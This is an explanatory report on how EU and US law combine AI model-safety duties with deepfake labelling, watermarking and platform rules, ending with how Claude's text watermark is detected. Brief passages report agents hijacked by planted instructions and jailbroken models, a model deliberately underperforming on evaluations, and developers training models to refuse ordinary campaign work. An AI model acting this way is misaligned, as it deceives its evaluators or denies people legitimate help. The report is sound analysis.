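# Combining AI safety rules with rules on labelling, provenance and platforms, and the risk to free expression

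## The two kinds of rule and how to tell when they go too far

Model safety requirements legally require developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to test for, report, reduce or insure against serious harm from a model's abilities or behaviour. Information-integrity rules are meant to help people know where content comes from, or to limit deceptive content. Governments now adopt both, sometimes in a single law. The pairing is odd because rules about dangerous products and rules about what people may publish have mostly developed separately, under different legal limits.

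The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains an example of each. Article 55 requires the company behind a very capable general-purpose model to mitigate "systemic risks". If tests show that the model can break into a hospital's computer network, the company must act to reduce that risk. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), an analysis of the Act's effects on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, notes that this duty applies to only a small number of models. These are the frontier models, which laws usually identify by the computing power used to train them. Article 50 requires an advertising firm that puts an AI-made likeness of a film star into a commercial to tell viewers that AI made it. This duty applies however powerful the model is, since even a cheap image generator can produce a convincing fake.

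Rules on information are much older and more numerous than AI safety rules. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) coded 409 national and international laws, drafts and policies on false or harmful online information from 1995 to 2025, and found that the yearly number rose from 11 in 2016 to 71 in 2025. Roughly 45% of the binding instruments punish people who create or knowingly spread prohibited content, and about a quarter let a designated body decide what is true. Rules like Article 50, which require labels, watermarks or similar disclosure, make up only about 4%, and nearly all of them date from after 2023. So a legislator who adds "information integrity" to an AI safety bill is borrowing from a field that usually relies on fines and prison.

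Here, a rule overreaches if it burdens lawful expression more than its aim requires. A rule also overreaches, even if it adds no such burden, when it gives an official or a company power to judge what is true or which viewpoints are acceptable and its aim doesn't require that power.

### From the model to the viewer

Suppose a political consultancy makes a video in which a city's mayor promises to close a hospital, though the mayor never said this. The video is a deepfake, meaning an image, audio or video made or altered with AI that falsely appears to show a real person, place or event. Several parties helped bring it to the public, and each has a name in European law.

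Article 55 applies to the developer of the underlying video model if that model is among the most capable. Article 50 does not expressly cover models, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) encourage developers to build transparency measures into their models, because this makes it easier for companies further down the chain to comply.

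The provider offers the finished video generator under its own name. It may be the developer or a firm that has retrained and rebranded somebody else's system. It must mark the content, which means putting a machine-readable sign in or on it to show that AI made or altered it. The sign can be a watermark (a hidden pattern that a detector can find) or provenance data (a record attached to the file that shows which tool made it and when). The duty still applies if the provider releases the system free of charge or as open source.

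The consultancy is the deployer because it uses the system to produce the video and decides how to use it. It must label the video with a notice that people can see or hear. Its employees do not count as separate deployers, and neither does a client who orders a video and leaves the use of AI to the agency. The European Commission also exempts private individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, even when they post a deepfake on social media. If a student had made the mayor's video for fun, the file would still need its machine-readable mark, but the AI Act would not require anyone to label it for viewers.

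A platform, meaning a service that hosts and spreads what its users post, is neither provider nor deployer if it only passes the video on. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to keep marks and labels intact but does not require them to. Binding duties come from a separate law, the Digital Services Act. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) describes how Article 35(1)(k) of that law lists prominent markings on deepfakes, and an easy tool for users to indicate such content, among the measures very large platforms can take to reduce systemic risks. Platforms start from a stronger position in the United States, where Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for what others post. This protection is known as intermediary immunity.

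Viewers have no duties, though the reporting tool involves them in labelling. Sekwenz doubts this can work well, because people often cannot recognise AI content and some will use the tool to cast doubt on genuine footage.

Lawmakers differ a good deal over who should bear the duties. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 American and EU bills and laws from 2022 to the start of 2025. Twenty-six put the duty to disclose on the people who use AI tools and 14 put it on model providers. The wider data of Abbas and colleagues show growing attention to platforms, which appeared in 38% of the instruments adopted before 2016 and in 69% of those from 2023 to 2025. Individual creators remain the most common target overall.

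### Three ways of combining the rules

The loosest way to combine the two kinds of rule is to put them in the same statute, as the AI Act does with model safety requirements and information-integrity rules. The statute can still keep them in separate articles that apply under different conditions and to different parties. A court could then strike out one and leave the other in force.

Governments can also have one regulator enforce both kinds of rule, whether or not the rules are in one law. The EU does this in part. Its AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, the office also enforces the transparency duties for the systems under its supervision, while national authorities handle the rest.

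The tightest combination puts both aims into one duty, and its effect on free expression depends on what the duty measures. In a mild example, the European Commission accepts that marking AI content at the model level may, where appropriate, be one of the measures a frontier developer uses to mitigate systemic risk under Article 55. A watermark then serves both aims without anyone having to judge what the content means.

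In 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared the security and political content of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with those of American models. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to derail them. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, that model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" narratives of the Chinese Communist Party as the American models did. The published comparison was not a condition of sale, but if a government made such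 a test a condition of release, the officials who check whether a model resists hijacking would also decide whether its political content was acceptable.

Combining the two kinds of rule has some practical advantages. The same company often trains the model, runs the product and must mark the output, so under two unconnected regimes it would have to supply overlapping records and might face different definitions of "provider". The technical work overlaps too, since a mark built into the model serves every product that uses it. One compliance system also costs less than two, which matters most to small firms.

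One reason to keep the rules apart is that they address different harms. A hijacked agent that sends out stolen passwords does damage whatever anyone believes, but the mayor's video does damage only if people see it, believe it and act on it, and may do none if it is obviously satire. The evidence also differs. In NIST's simulated environment, an evaluator could see whether the agent sent the phishing email. To score a narrative as misleading, an evaluator needs an agreed account of the truth, which is often the very thing in dispute on political questions. The two kinds of rule also meet different legal limits. A requirement to test software for hacking ability mostly regulates conduct, while courts examine a requirement about the content of a political video much more severely because it regulates speech.

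Most of the arguments for combining the rules concern shared definitions, filings and marks. The objections have force where a duty depends on what content means. That leaves a fair amount of room for laws that share definitions, filings and marks but keep the judgements separate.

### American law: how hard a court looks

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids federal and state governments to abridge freedom of speech. Lawyers dispute whether the output of an AI system is speech at all. In *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that it is protected and that most current proposals, such as bans on AI companions for minors, would fail the strictest constitutional test. Opponents argue that a machine intends nothing and therefore expresses nothing, so its output should not receive the highest protection. This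 dispute matters less for labelling and platform rules, because they also affect people. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Sunstein (2024) argues that a restriction on AI may raise serious constitutional issues if it affects human speakers, viewers or readers, which would include the consultancy and the city's voters.

A court next asks how the rule picks out the speech it burdens. A content-based rule targets speech because of its topic, idea or message, and it faces strict scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) explains that courts presume such a rule unconstitutional and uphold it only if the government proves that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A ban on deepfakes of election candidates is content-based because whether it applies depends on what the video shows. A rule that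 banned deepfakes mocking the mayor but allowed flattering ones would be viewpoint-based, which is even harder to justify. Some narrow categories of speech, including fraud, defamation and obscenity, have little or no protection, but falsehood as such is not among them.

Intermediate scrutiny applies to rules that burden speech without regard to its content. The case usually cited is *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), in which the Supreme Court upheld New York City's control of the sound volume at concerts in Central Park. According to The Regulatory Review's *Are Government Restrictions on AI Constitutional?* (2025), the rule must be content-neutral, serve a significant government interest, be narrowly tailored to that interest, and leave open ample other channels of communication. Narrow tailoring is easier to show here than under strict scrutiny, because the government need not choose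 the least restrictive means. A rule on platform design, such as a limit on automatic playback for every kind of video, has a fair chance of falling under this test.

Mandatory labels are also compelled speech, words that the state forces a person or company to say, and compelled speech can draw strict scrutiny. The important exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which concerned a lawyer whose advertisement did not tell clients that they might owe costs if they lost. Under *Zauderer*, a government may require a commercial speaker to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own goods or services. The requirement need only be reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome.

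The reach of this lighter test is unsettled. A New York federal court applied it in August 2026 to a law on platforms' moderation policies, but the federal appeals court for the western states had refused to apply it to a nearly identical Californian law, according to legal commentary on Mondaq. The free-speech group FIRE argues in *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* that a blanket duty to disclose AI use in any content falls outside the exception. The argument has some force. A notice that a bank's commercial uses an AI-made actor is much like a fact about a product, but the same notice in the middle of a comedian's sketch about the mayor would interrupt the speaker's own message, even though the sketch isn't selling anything.

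Platforms can raise their own speech claims. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that platforms' choices about which views to carry are expressive. An order to remove a video may therefore burden the platform's speech as well as that of the person who posted it.

### Human rights law: the same four steps for every rule

European courts and international bodies test each restriction on expression in a series of steps, without first sorting the rule into a tier. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights both protect expression but allow restrictions that pass these steps. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights works similarly.

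A restriction must first meet the test of legality, which requires a law clear enough for people to foresee what it forbids. A ban on "harmful AI content" with no definition would probably fail this test. The restriction must also pursue a legitimate aim from a recognised list, such as protecting the rights of others or public order. It must be necessary, meaning that there is a real and pressing need that a milder measure would not meet. If a label would stop voters from taking the mayor's video as genuine, a ban needs further reasons. Finally, the restriction must be proportionate, meaning that the public's gain justifies the speaker's loss. That loss includes the penalty, so a prison term can make a rule disproportionate when a modest fine would not.

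This method gives governments more room than strict scrutiny does, because it has no presumption against rules aimed at particular content. Claimants can also use it to argue that a state must act. Abbas and colleagues describe *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025), in which former members of parliament complained that the government had failed to investigate and counter Russian disinformation around British votes. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, but it considered whether states have a positive duty to protect elections against sufficiently serious foreign interference. American free-speech law has no clear counterpart to such a duty.

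### Five questions to put to any rule

Legal tests vary by country, and judges often apply them years after a law takes effect. Asking five questions about a rule's design reveals the same dangers earlier, and the questions apply as easily to a Chinese regulation as to a Californian one.

The first thing to check is what triggers the duty, which can be a technique, a harm or falsity. Seventeen of the 43 texts that Fábrega and colleagues studied cover content if AI played any part in it. Read literally, that includes a spelling correction or a photograph that a phone camera brightens automatically. Ten others cover only content that would falsely appear real, which is far narrower but excludes an obviously fake pornographic image of a real person, even though the victim still suffers. A technique trigger tends to cover too much lawful expression, but it doesn't require an official to rule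 on truth. A falsity trigger does, and 104 of the 409 instruments counted by Abbas and colleagues empower somebody to make that ruling. Harm triggers, such as the publication of an intimate image without consent, avoid both problems when the law defines the harm tightly. "Public order" is too loose a definition, and it or a similar term appears in 91 of the laws.

Disclosure duties burden speakers and companies differently. A duty on everyone who uses AI tools covers a vast number of people, is hard to enforce, and can take away their anonymity. Fábrega and colleagues point to a Colorado law that requires users to embed the tool's identity and the time of creation in a file's metadata, which most users would not know how to do. Duties on providers affect fewer and better equipped parties, but they apply to everything the system produces, including private drafts and obvious jokes.

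A minister, an agency, a court or the platform's own staff may decide whether the duty is met. In a preliminary review, Abbas and colleagues found that laws on truth and falsity commonly leave the initial decision to ministers or administrative bodies, with courts hearing appeals. Judges have begun to reject some of these laws. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down provisions for an official unit to identify false information about the Indian government, and in 2025 Mongolia's Constitutional Court invalidated a criminal provision on false information. By the end of 2025, no court had struck down any platform-governance instrument in the data. This offers only limited reassurance, because the data leave out American state laws, many of which opponents have challenged in court.

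Speed and penalty together determine how much care a company can take. Fines appear in 70% of the 409 instruments and imprisonment in 59%. The AI Act sets a large penalty but allows time to comply. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine for breaching the transparency duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but systems already on the market before August 2026 have until 2 December to add marks, so companies can plan ahead. A platform that faces a fine and has only a few hours to deal with a complaint is unlikely to stop to work out whether the mayor's video is satire, because deleting it is safer.

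The last question is what recourse a wronged speaker has. Mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Sekwenz cites an analysis of COVID-19 warning labels on TikTok in which 37.3% of the videos examined carried a warning although their information was benign. Platforms can also remove a post, which is worse for the speaker than a wrong label. By late April 2026, platforms had filed about 153 million statements under "synthetic media" in the EU's database of moderation decisions. About 130 million reported removal of content, and only 1.4 million reported a label. These figures count statements, not separate items, and do not establish that a platform acted because the content was synthetic. They suggest, however, that a speaker may lose a post entirely if a detector mistakes genuine footage for a fake.

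Legislators seem at least partly aware of the problem. Among the instruments that Abbas and colleagues could classify, 70% of those that grant a power to determine truth expressly provide for judicial review or appeal, compared with 40% of those that grant no such power. How much this right helps depends on whether the courts are independent and how quickly they rule, since a judgment that restores a campaign video three months after the vote does the speaker little good.

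## The European Union's linked rules on models, labels and platforms

The European Union splits its rules between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. Neither provides for testing a model's safety and truthfulness together. The two laws still overlap, because developers must treat mass manipulation as a safety risk and the European Commission enforces much of both.

### Duties on the most capable models

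The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Computing power is a proxy for whether a model's abilities match those of the most advanced models, and it may be getting less accurate. The safety part of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, comes with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They had assumed that the safety duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. They urged the Commission to update it or give developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

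Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The voluntary code turns these duties into a procedure. The developer first writes a framework that defines levels of risk and the protections each would need. Before releasing a model, it identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether the result is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds protections and starts again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this continues until every identified risk is acceptable. Testers must try to draw out the model's full abilities with at least the skill of a realistic attacker, and allow for the model deliberately underperforming.

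The developer then sends a report to the Commission's AI Office. According to the law firm BCLP, the developer must also report an incident within two days if the model has led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. The Act does not require the office to approve a model before release. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission began to enforce them only on 2 August 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) reported.

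### Manipulation as a safety risk

Signatories of the 2025 code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and "harmful manipulation". The first three are familiar from other debates about AI safety, while the fourth makes an information harm part of European model safety. The code describes harmful manipulation as the risk that a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

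This definition can apply whether or not the statements involved are false. A campaign that sends millions of people true messages, each chosen to match the recipient's fears, could qualify, while one fabricated news article would not. The developer assesses what the model enables people to do at scale, and no official has to rule on a particular claim.

The code does mention false content elsewhere, in a list of examples that developers must draw on when they look for further risks. The list includes "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content" as well as risks to freedom of expression, so a developer should in principle consider both kinds of risk. The code also limits systemic risks to those that are specific to the most advanced abilities, have a significant impact on the European market and can spread at scale. Fake articles that any basic model can write should therefore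 fall outside that definition.

The greater danger to expression probably comes from how developers reduce the risk. Nobody has a clear test for telling manipulation from ordinary political persuasion, so a cautious company might train its model to refuse most campaign work. A volunteer who wanted help with a leaflet would then lose a useful tool and, because no official had restricted anything, would have no decision to appeal. The code encourages targeted protections that leave useful abilities intact, but its example comes from biomedical research, where harmful and useful abilities are somewhat easier to separate.

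### What Article 50 requires

Under paragraph 1, the provider of a chatbot must design it so that people learn, at the latest when the exchange begins, that they are dealing with AI. No notice is necessary if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. There is also an exemption for systems that the law authorises for detecting and investigating crime, though not for those through which the public reports it.

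The European Commission's guidelines apply the disclosure duty in Article 50 to AI agents, which carry out tasks such as bookings for a user. Under the guidelines, an agent that writes to a landlord must disclose that it is AI and whom it is acting for. Article 50 does not mention the user's identity, so the guidelines, which are not binding, seem to go further than the law. They could stop people from making anonymous enquiries through an agent.

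Paragraph 2 requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text, and to make the content detectable as AI-made. The duty applies whether or not the content looks real or deceives anyone. The main exemption covers standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter the user's input. According to the Irish law firm William Fry, grammar correction, translation and technical enhancement are exempt, but summaries need a mark, as do paraphrases that change meaning, style or structure. Reed Smith (2026), another law firm, also lists source code, short outputs and messages between machines as exempt. Such a broad duty would be hard to justify for visible labels, but it is easier to defend for marks that readers never see, because they leave the speaker's message unchanged.

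Paragraph 3 requires organisations to tell people when they use AI to recognise those people's emotions or sort them by biometric features. It has little to do with published content.

Paragraph 4 requires deployers to label deepfakes, a term European law uses more broadly than most people do. The content must resemble existing people, objects, places or events and falsely appear authentic, but the Commission treats anything that could plausibly exist as existing. According to Reed Smith, this covers a photorealistic portrait of an invented person. Greenberg Traurig (2026) noted that the draft guidelines do not require the deployer to intend deception. Regulators are to consider the degree of resemblance, the message, the setting and what the audience expects. An AI-made background in a film will usually need no label, but a digital replica of an actor will. An advertiser may show a real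 product against an artificial background without a label, but must label an AI image that makes the product look better than it is.

Deployers who use deepfakes in art, satire or fiction must still disclose them, but have a lighter duty: they can do so in a way that does not spoil the work, for instance in the credits. The Commission interprets this narrowly. The work must be "evidently" creative, and Reed Smith reports that where content is both informative and creative, its informative character always prevails. This is a problem for political satire, which often informs and mocks at once. A comedy programme that uses a deepfake of a finance minister to explain a real budget could need the full label. An obvious caricature should need no disclosure, since it doesn't appear authentic, but satire that depends on viewers being briefly unsure whether it is real has less protection. This reading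 seems more likely than anything else in Article 50 to burden lawful expression more than necessary.

The same paragraph covers text published to inform people about matters of public interest. The deployer must disclose AI use unless a human has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility. Hamit (2026) reported for the Anadolu news agency, in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*, that checking only the spelling and formatting is not enough. The exemption keeps regulators largely out of newsrooms, but it also means readers can't infer from a missing label that a journalist wrote the article.

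Paragraph 5 requires all of this information to be clear and accessible, and to reach people no later than their first exposure to the content. Reed Smith adds that one notice at the start is not enough when some of the audience can be expected to join later, as with radio.

### The code on marking and labelling

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drafted by six independent experts and published on 10 June 2026, describes one way to meet these duties. Providers that sign it commit to marking most content with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark because it cannot carry metadata, and text shorter than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) needs no watermark.

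Providers must also offer a free detector, though smaller providers may charge heavy users. The detector must not keep what people upload. It must recognise marks after ordinary changes such as compression, cropping and screenshots, and providers must test it against deliberate attempts to remove or forge them. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, so that a journalist with a suspicious image does not have to try every company's tool.

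The metadata must state whether AI made or altered the content. The code encourages providers to add the name of the system and the time, but not privacy-sensitive information about the user. This makes the code much safer for anonymous speech than a rule that ties content to its author. Logging outputs is optional, and the code contains no general commitment to keep users' prompts.

Deployers commit to using an icon with the letters "AI", or an equivalent label, that viewers can notice without clicking. On a video it appears at the beginning, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals. Audio opens with a short spoken disclaimer. In user tests in several member states, icons with an added word such as "modified" were significantly clearer than the letters alone, so the Commission offers separate icons for content that AI generated and content that it modified. The code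 explicitly limits the label to showing the content's origin, without implying that the content is untrustworthy, but viewers may not understand it that way.

To qualify for the exemption for text, media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories must record who holds editorial responsibility and publish contact details, which can be for a role rather than a named person. A professional blogger can therefore remain anonymous to readers, though probably not to a regulator.

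By 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories to the labelling code, of which 103 had signed the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta had declined to sign the 2025 code for general-purpose models, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed the safety chapter of the 2025 code but is not on the labelling list. Companies evidently do not see the two kinds of rule as one package. The deployers include advertising agencies, Greek news sites, Lufthansa and the National Bank of Romania, but no political party.

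The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate on 8 and 9 July. Reed Smith explains that signatories can use it throughout the EU to show compliance, although it is not conclusive proof. Authorities may also treat adherence as a reason to reduce a fine. The code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show compliance in other ways and may receive more requests for information. This pressure to sign matters less for free expression than it would elsewhere, because the commitments concern icons, file formats and detectors, not which opinions a model may express.

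### What the Digital Services Act adds

The DSA's heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights such as freedom of expression, and negative effects on civic discourse and elections. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and proportionate measures against the risks they find. Labelling deepfakes is one option, so a platform that controls the risk in another way does not automatically break the law.

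The Commission's 2024 election guidelines are more specific. According to Sekwenz, they recommend that large platforms label realistic synthetic media clearly, give users simple tools for adding labels, and keep a label attached when somebody shares the post on the same platform. Several platforms were already labelling before the AI Act required deployers to do so. TikTok told Anadolu that it had tagged more than 3 billion videos. Google signed the code but warned that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people.

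A July 2026 regulation amending the AI Act linked it more closely to the DSA. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the AI Office now has exclusive power over most AI systems that form part of a very large platform. The office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. The Commission, which includes the AI Office, also enforces the DSA's risk duties against the same platforms. A company therefore deals with one authority and is less likely to receive contradictory orders, but a political institution also gains several ways to pressure a company whose moderation it dislikes.

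### A campaign video under all three sets of duties

The video of the mayor promising to close a hospital shows how the duties fit together. Suppose the consultancy made it for a rival party by replacing the mayor's voice in real footage.

If the underlying model is powerful enough, its developer will have assessed the risk of harmful manipulation before release. One misleading video would hardly change that assessment. If the party used the model to produce a different promise for each of a million voters, that would be much closer to what the code describes.

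The video generator's provider marks the file with signed metadata and a watermark. If the provider has signed the code, its terms of use also forbid people to remove the metadata. The consultancy then adds a visible label, such as the icon for modified content, at the start and again during the video. The consultancy could not easily claim the lighter treatment for satire by adding a few jokes, because the video is also presented as information for voters about the hospital.

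When the consultancy posts the video, the platform should already have assessed what realistic fakes could do to an election. The platform may keep the label, add its own, show the video to fewer people or remove it. If it restricts the video, it must explain why, and the consultancy can complain to the platform and take the dispute to an independent body.

If a supporter then extracts the ten most damaging seconds, losing the icon, and posts the clip as a private individual, the AI Act does not require that person to restore the label. The watermark may survive, but it helps viewers only if somebody checks for it, so in practice only the platform is in a position to warn them. The linked duties are weakest at this stage, which is often when political videos spread fastest.

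### Where the definitions fail to match

These duties use similar language but cover different things.

| Duty | Who acts | Must AI be involved? | Must the content look authentic? | Special rule for satire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking, AI Act Article 50(2) | Provider | Yes | No | No |
| Deepfake label, AI Act Article 50(4) | Professional deployer | Yes | Yes | Yes, lighter disclosure |
| Public-interest text, AI Act Article 50(4) | Professional deployer | Yes | No | No |
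| Deepfake measures, DSA Article 35(1)(k) | Very large platform | No | Yes | No |

A cartoon from an image generator needs only a mark. The publisher of an AI-written article on vaccines may have to label it, but the DSA's deepfake provision does not apply because it covers only images, audio and video. The AI Act does not cover a photograph that a forger alters by hand, although a platform may still label it under the DSA. None of the four duties covers a genuine photograph of a riot with a false date, even though it can mislead people just as effectively.

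Sekwenz's paper, which examined a March draft of the labelling code, concentrates on the harder problem of how much AI involvement should trigger a label. A video may have AI subtitles, a corrected voice, better lighting and an extended background even though everything in it really happened. The icon for generated content is meant for material with no human-created elements apart from the prompt, and the icon for modified content is for human work that AI has partly altered. A producer cannot tell from either category whether a beauty filter or a slightly extended background requires disclosure. Sekwenz suggests asking whether AI materially changed the person, event, statement or evidence that the content represents.

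The Commission's final guidelines of July settle some of these cases, particularly for marking. Their broader test for deepfakes depends on the message and its context, as Sekwenz suggested. It should spare many trivial edits from a visible label, which is good for free expression. But it also creates uncertainty, since a small publisher must predict how a regulator would judge the audience's expectations and may label everything to be safe. A platform must make the same prediction about other people's posts, while knowing much less about how they were made.

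### The amended timetable

The EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. It left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged. Most of Article 50, including the duty to label deepfakes, kept its original start date of 2 August 2026.

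Marking was the exception. The Commission had proposed six extra months for generators already on the market, and the European Parliament wanted three. Industry asked for twelve, according to William Fry's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). The negotiators settled on four, making the deadline 2 December 2026. Generators that first came onto the market on or after 2 August had to mark their output immediately.

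Deepfakes made before the labelling rules take effect do not need labels. According to Reed Smith, what counts for images, audio and video is the date of creation, but for text it is the date of publication. An article that AI wrote in July may therefore need a label if it was published in September, while a deepfake made in July does not.

William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), published the day after the deadline, confirmed that the marking duty now covered older generators. New bans on systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent began on the same day. Fines for missing marks were unlikely within days, because an authority must first examine a system and hear the provider. Some authorities are also new to the job. Poland's gained the power to inspect and punish only on 28 October, as MediaNews' *Od 2 grudnia starsze generatory AI też muszą znakować treści*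 (2026) reported. The country's digital ministry reminded people in the last week before the deadline that AI content doesn't always need a visible label, which suggests it expected some confusion between marking and labelling.

### The charge of censorship

The most serious free-speech objection concerns the DSA, especially its reference to "civic discourse", which the law does not define. A platform that does too little about a risk can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, so its lawyers may prefer to remove a lawful but heated post even without an order from the Commission.

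The American government calls the result censorship. In July 2025, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published a report on the DSA based partly on documents from technology companies. According to the report, a Commission workshop exercise classed the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. Critics also point to a letter that Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the DSA, sent to Elon Musk in August 2024. Breton wrote about the risks of harmful content shortly before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. The Commission distanced itself from the letter's timing and wording. In December 2025, the State Department barred Breton from entering the United States.

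The Commission replies that the DSA does not require platforms to remove lawful content. Other European and national laws determine what is illegal, and the DSA obliges platforms to consider freedom of expression and to let users contest decisions. This describes the text correctly but only partly answers the objection, which is about what a company will do to avoid a dispute with its regulator.

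The decision against X gives the American charge little support. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined the company €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. It found that X had misled users by selling "verified" checkmarks without meaningfully checking who was behind the accounts, kept an inadequate public archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to public data. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, called the fine an attack on the American people. But the Commission could reach all three findings without judging whether any post was true or any opinion acceptable. The checkmark finding came closest to regulating speech, but it concerned what X told users about its own service.

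Another part of the case, still open when the Commission imposed the fine, would test the charge better. The Commission had been investigating since December 2023 whether X did enough against illegal content and information manipulation, including through Community Notes, a system in which users add context to posts. To find a breach there, it would have to decide how much manipulation is too much and whether X's response was good enough, which is much closer to a judgement about political speech.

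In the EU database that Sekwenz examined, platforms attributed 98% of their decisions on synthetic media to their own initiative, and notices from officially recognised "trusted flaggers" played only a marginal role. This suggests that officials and their partners are not ordering removals one by one. Companies may still be removing content early because they fear a fine, or they may simply want to keep fakes off their services. The figures do not show which motive applies.

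American speakers have a more concrete complaint about the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines apply the labelling duty to a foreign deployer that posts a deepfake on the globally accessible internet and foresees its use in the EU. The law firm Reed Smith expects companies to find the duty hard to avoid without blocking European visitors. An American consultancy might therefore have to label a video about an American election to satisfy a European rule, or block Europeans from seeing it. This burden is modest compared with removal, but it falls on political speech outside Europe. It also arises without any official having to interpret a vague phrase such as "civic discourse".

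## The Claude text watermark and what machine marks can prove

The marking duty in Europe's AI Act soon affected writers outside Europe. On 10 August 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, announced on an updated help page that Claude would mark the text and files it generates, PPC Land reported. The marks would apply worldwide, and GeekWire pointed out that users could not turn them off.

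On the page, Anthropic promised an imperceptible watermark that would leave meaning, quality and readability unchanged, but it did not explain the method. The technology writer John Gruber first guessed, in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), that Anthropic would hide invisible characters in the text. Some news reports said that marking had begun on 2 August, but Search Engine Journal found that the page did not name any model that already carried a mark. Anthropic explained the method on 14 August in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), which described the watermark as a feature of future models. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including older ones that had until 2 December to comply.

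Anthropic said it marked text because of the AI Act and the EU's labelling code, which it had signed. It said it applied the marks worldwide because it did not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region". Gruber found this hard to believe from a company reportedly about to seek a stock-market value of $2 trillion. Location is an awkward basis for deciding which text to mark, since an American firm can build Claude into a product that it sells in Europe. Still, Anthropic chose to mark everyone's text, and people in countries with no marking law had no say.

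Google watermarked text in its Gemini app before Claude carried such a mark. OpenAI had developed a text watermark for ChatGPT but decided against using it. According to Fábrega and colleagues, its stated reasons were that even a low rate of false alarms was a concern, that people could easily remove the mark, and that it might stigmatise non-native speakers who use AI legitimately. In one survey, 30% of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if it watermarked its output.

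### How a secret key leaves a pattern in text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. In Anthropic's example, a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and" could reasonably continue with "overcast" or "grey", but hardly with "sugary". A watermark uses the choice between the reasonable words.

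In the simplest kind of text watermark, the software combines a secret key with the last few words to produce a number that looks random, but that anyone with the same key and words can reproduce. It uses this number to sort all possible next words into a favoured half and an unfavoured half, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a favoured word. The sorting changes at every step, so "grey" may be favoured in one sentence and unfavoured in the next. A reader without the key sees no pattern, because there is no fixed list of favoured words.

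The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model or the user's original request. It repeats the sorting at each word and counts how many words fall in the favoured half. Text without the watermark should score about 50%. If a text has T words and G of them are favoured, the detector calculates how far the count is from chance:

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

Suppose 130 of a text's 200 words are favoured. Chance alone would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7, so z = (130 − 100)/√50 ≈ 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score this high. That is strong evidence in a single case, but running the test on a billion human-written texts would wrongly flag roughly 11,000 of them.

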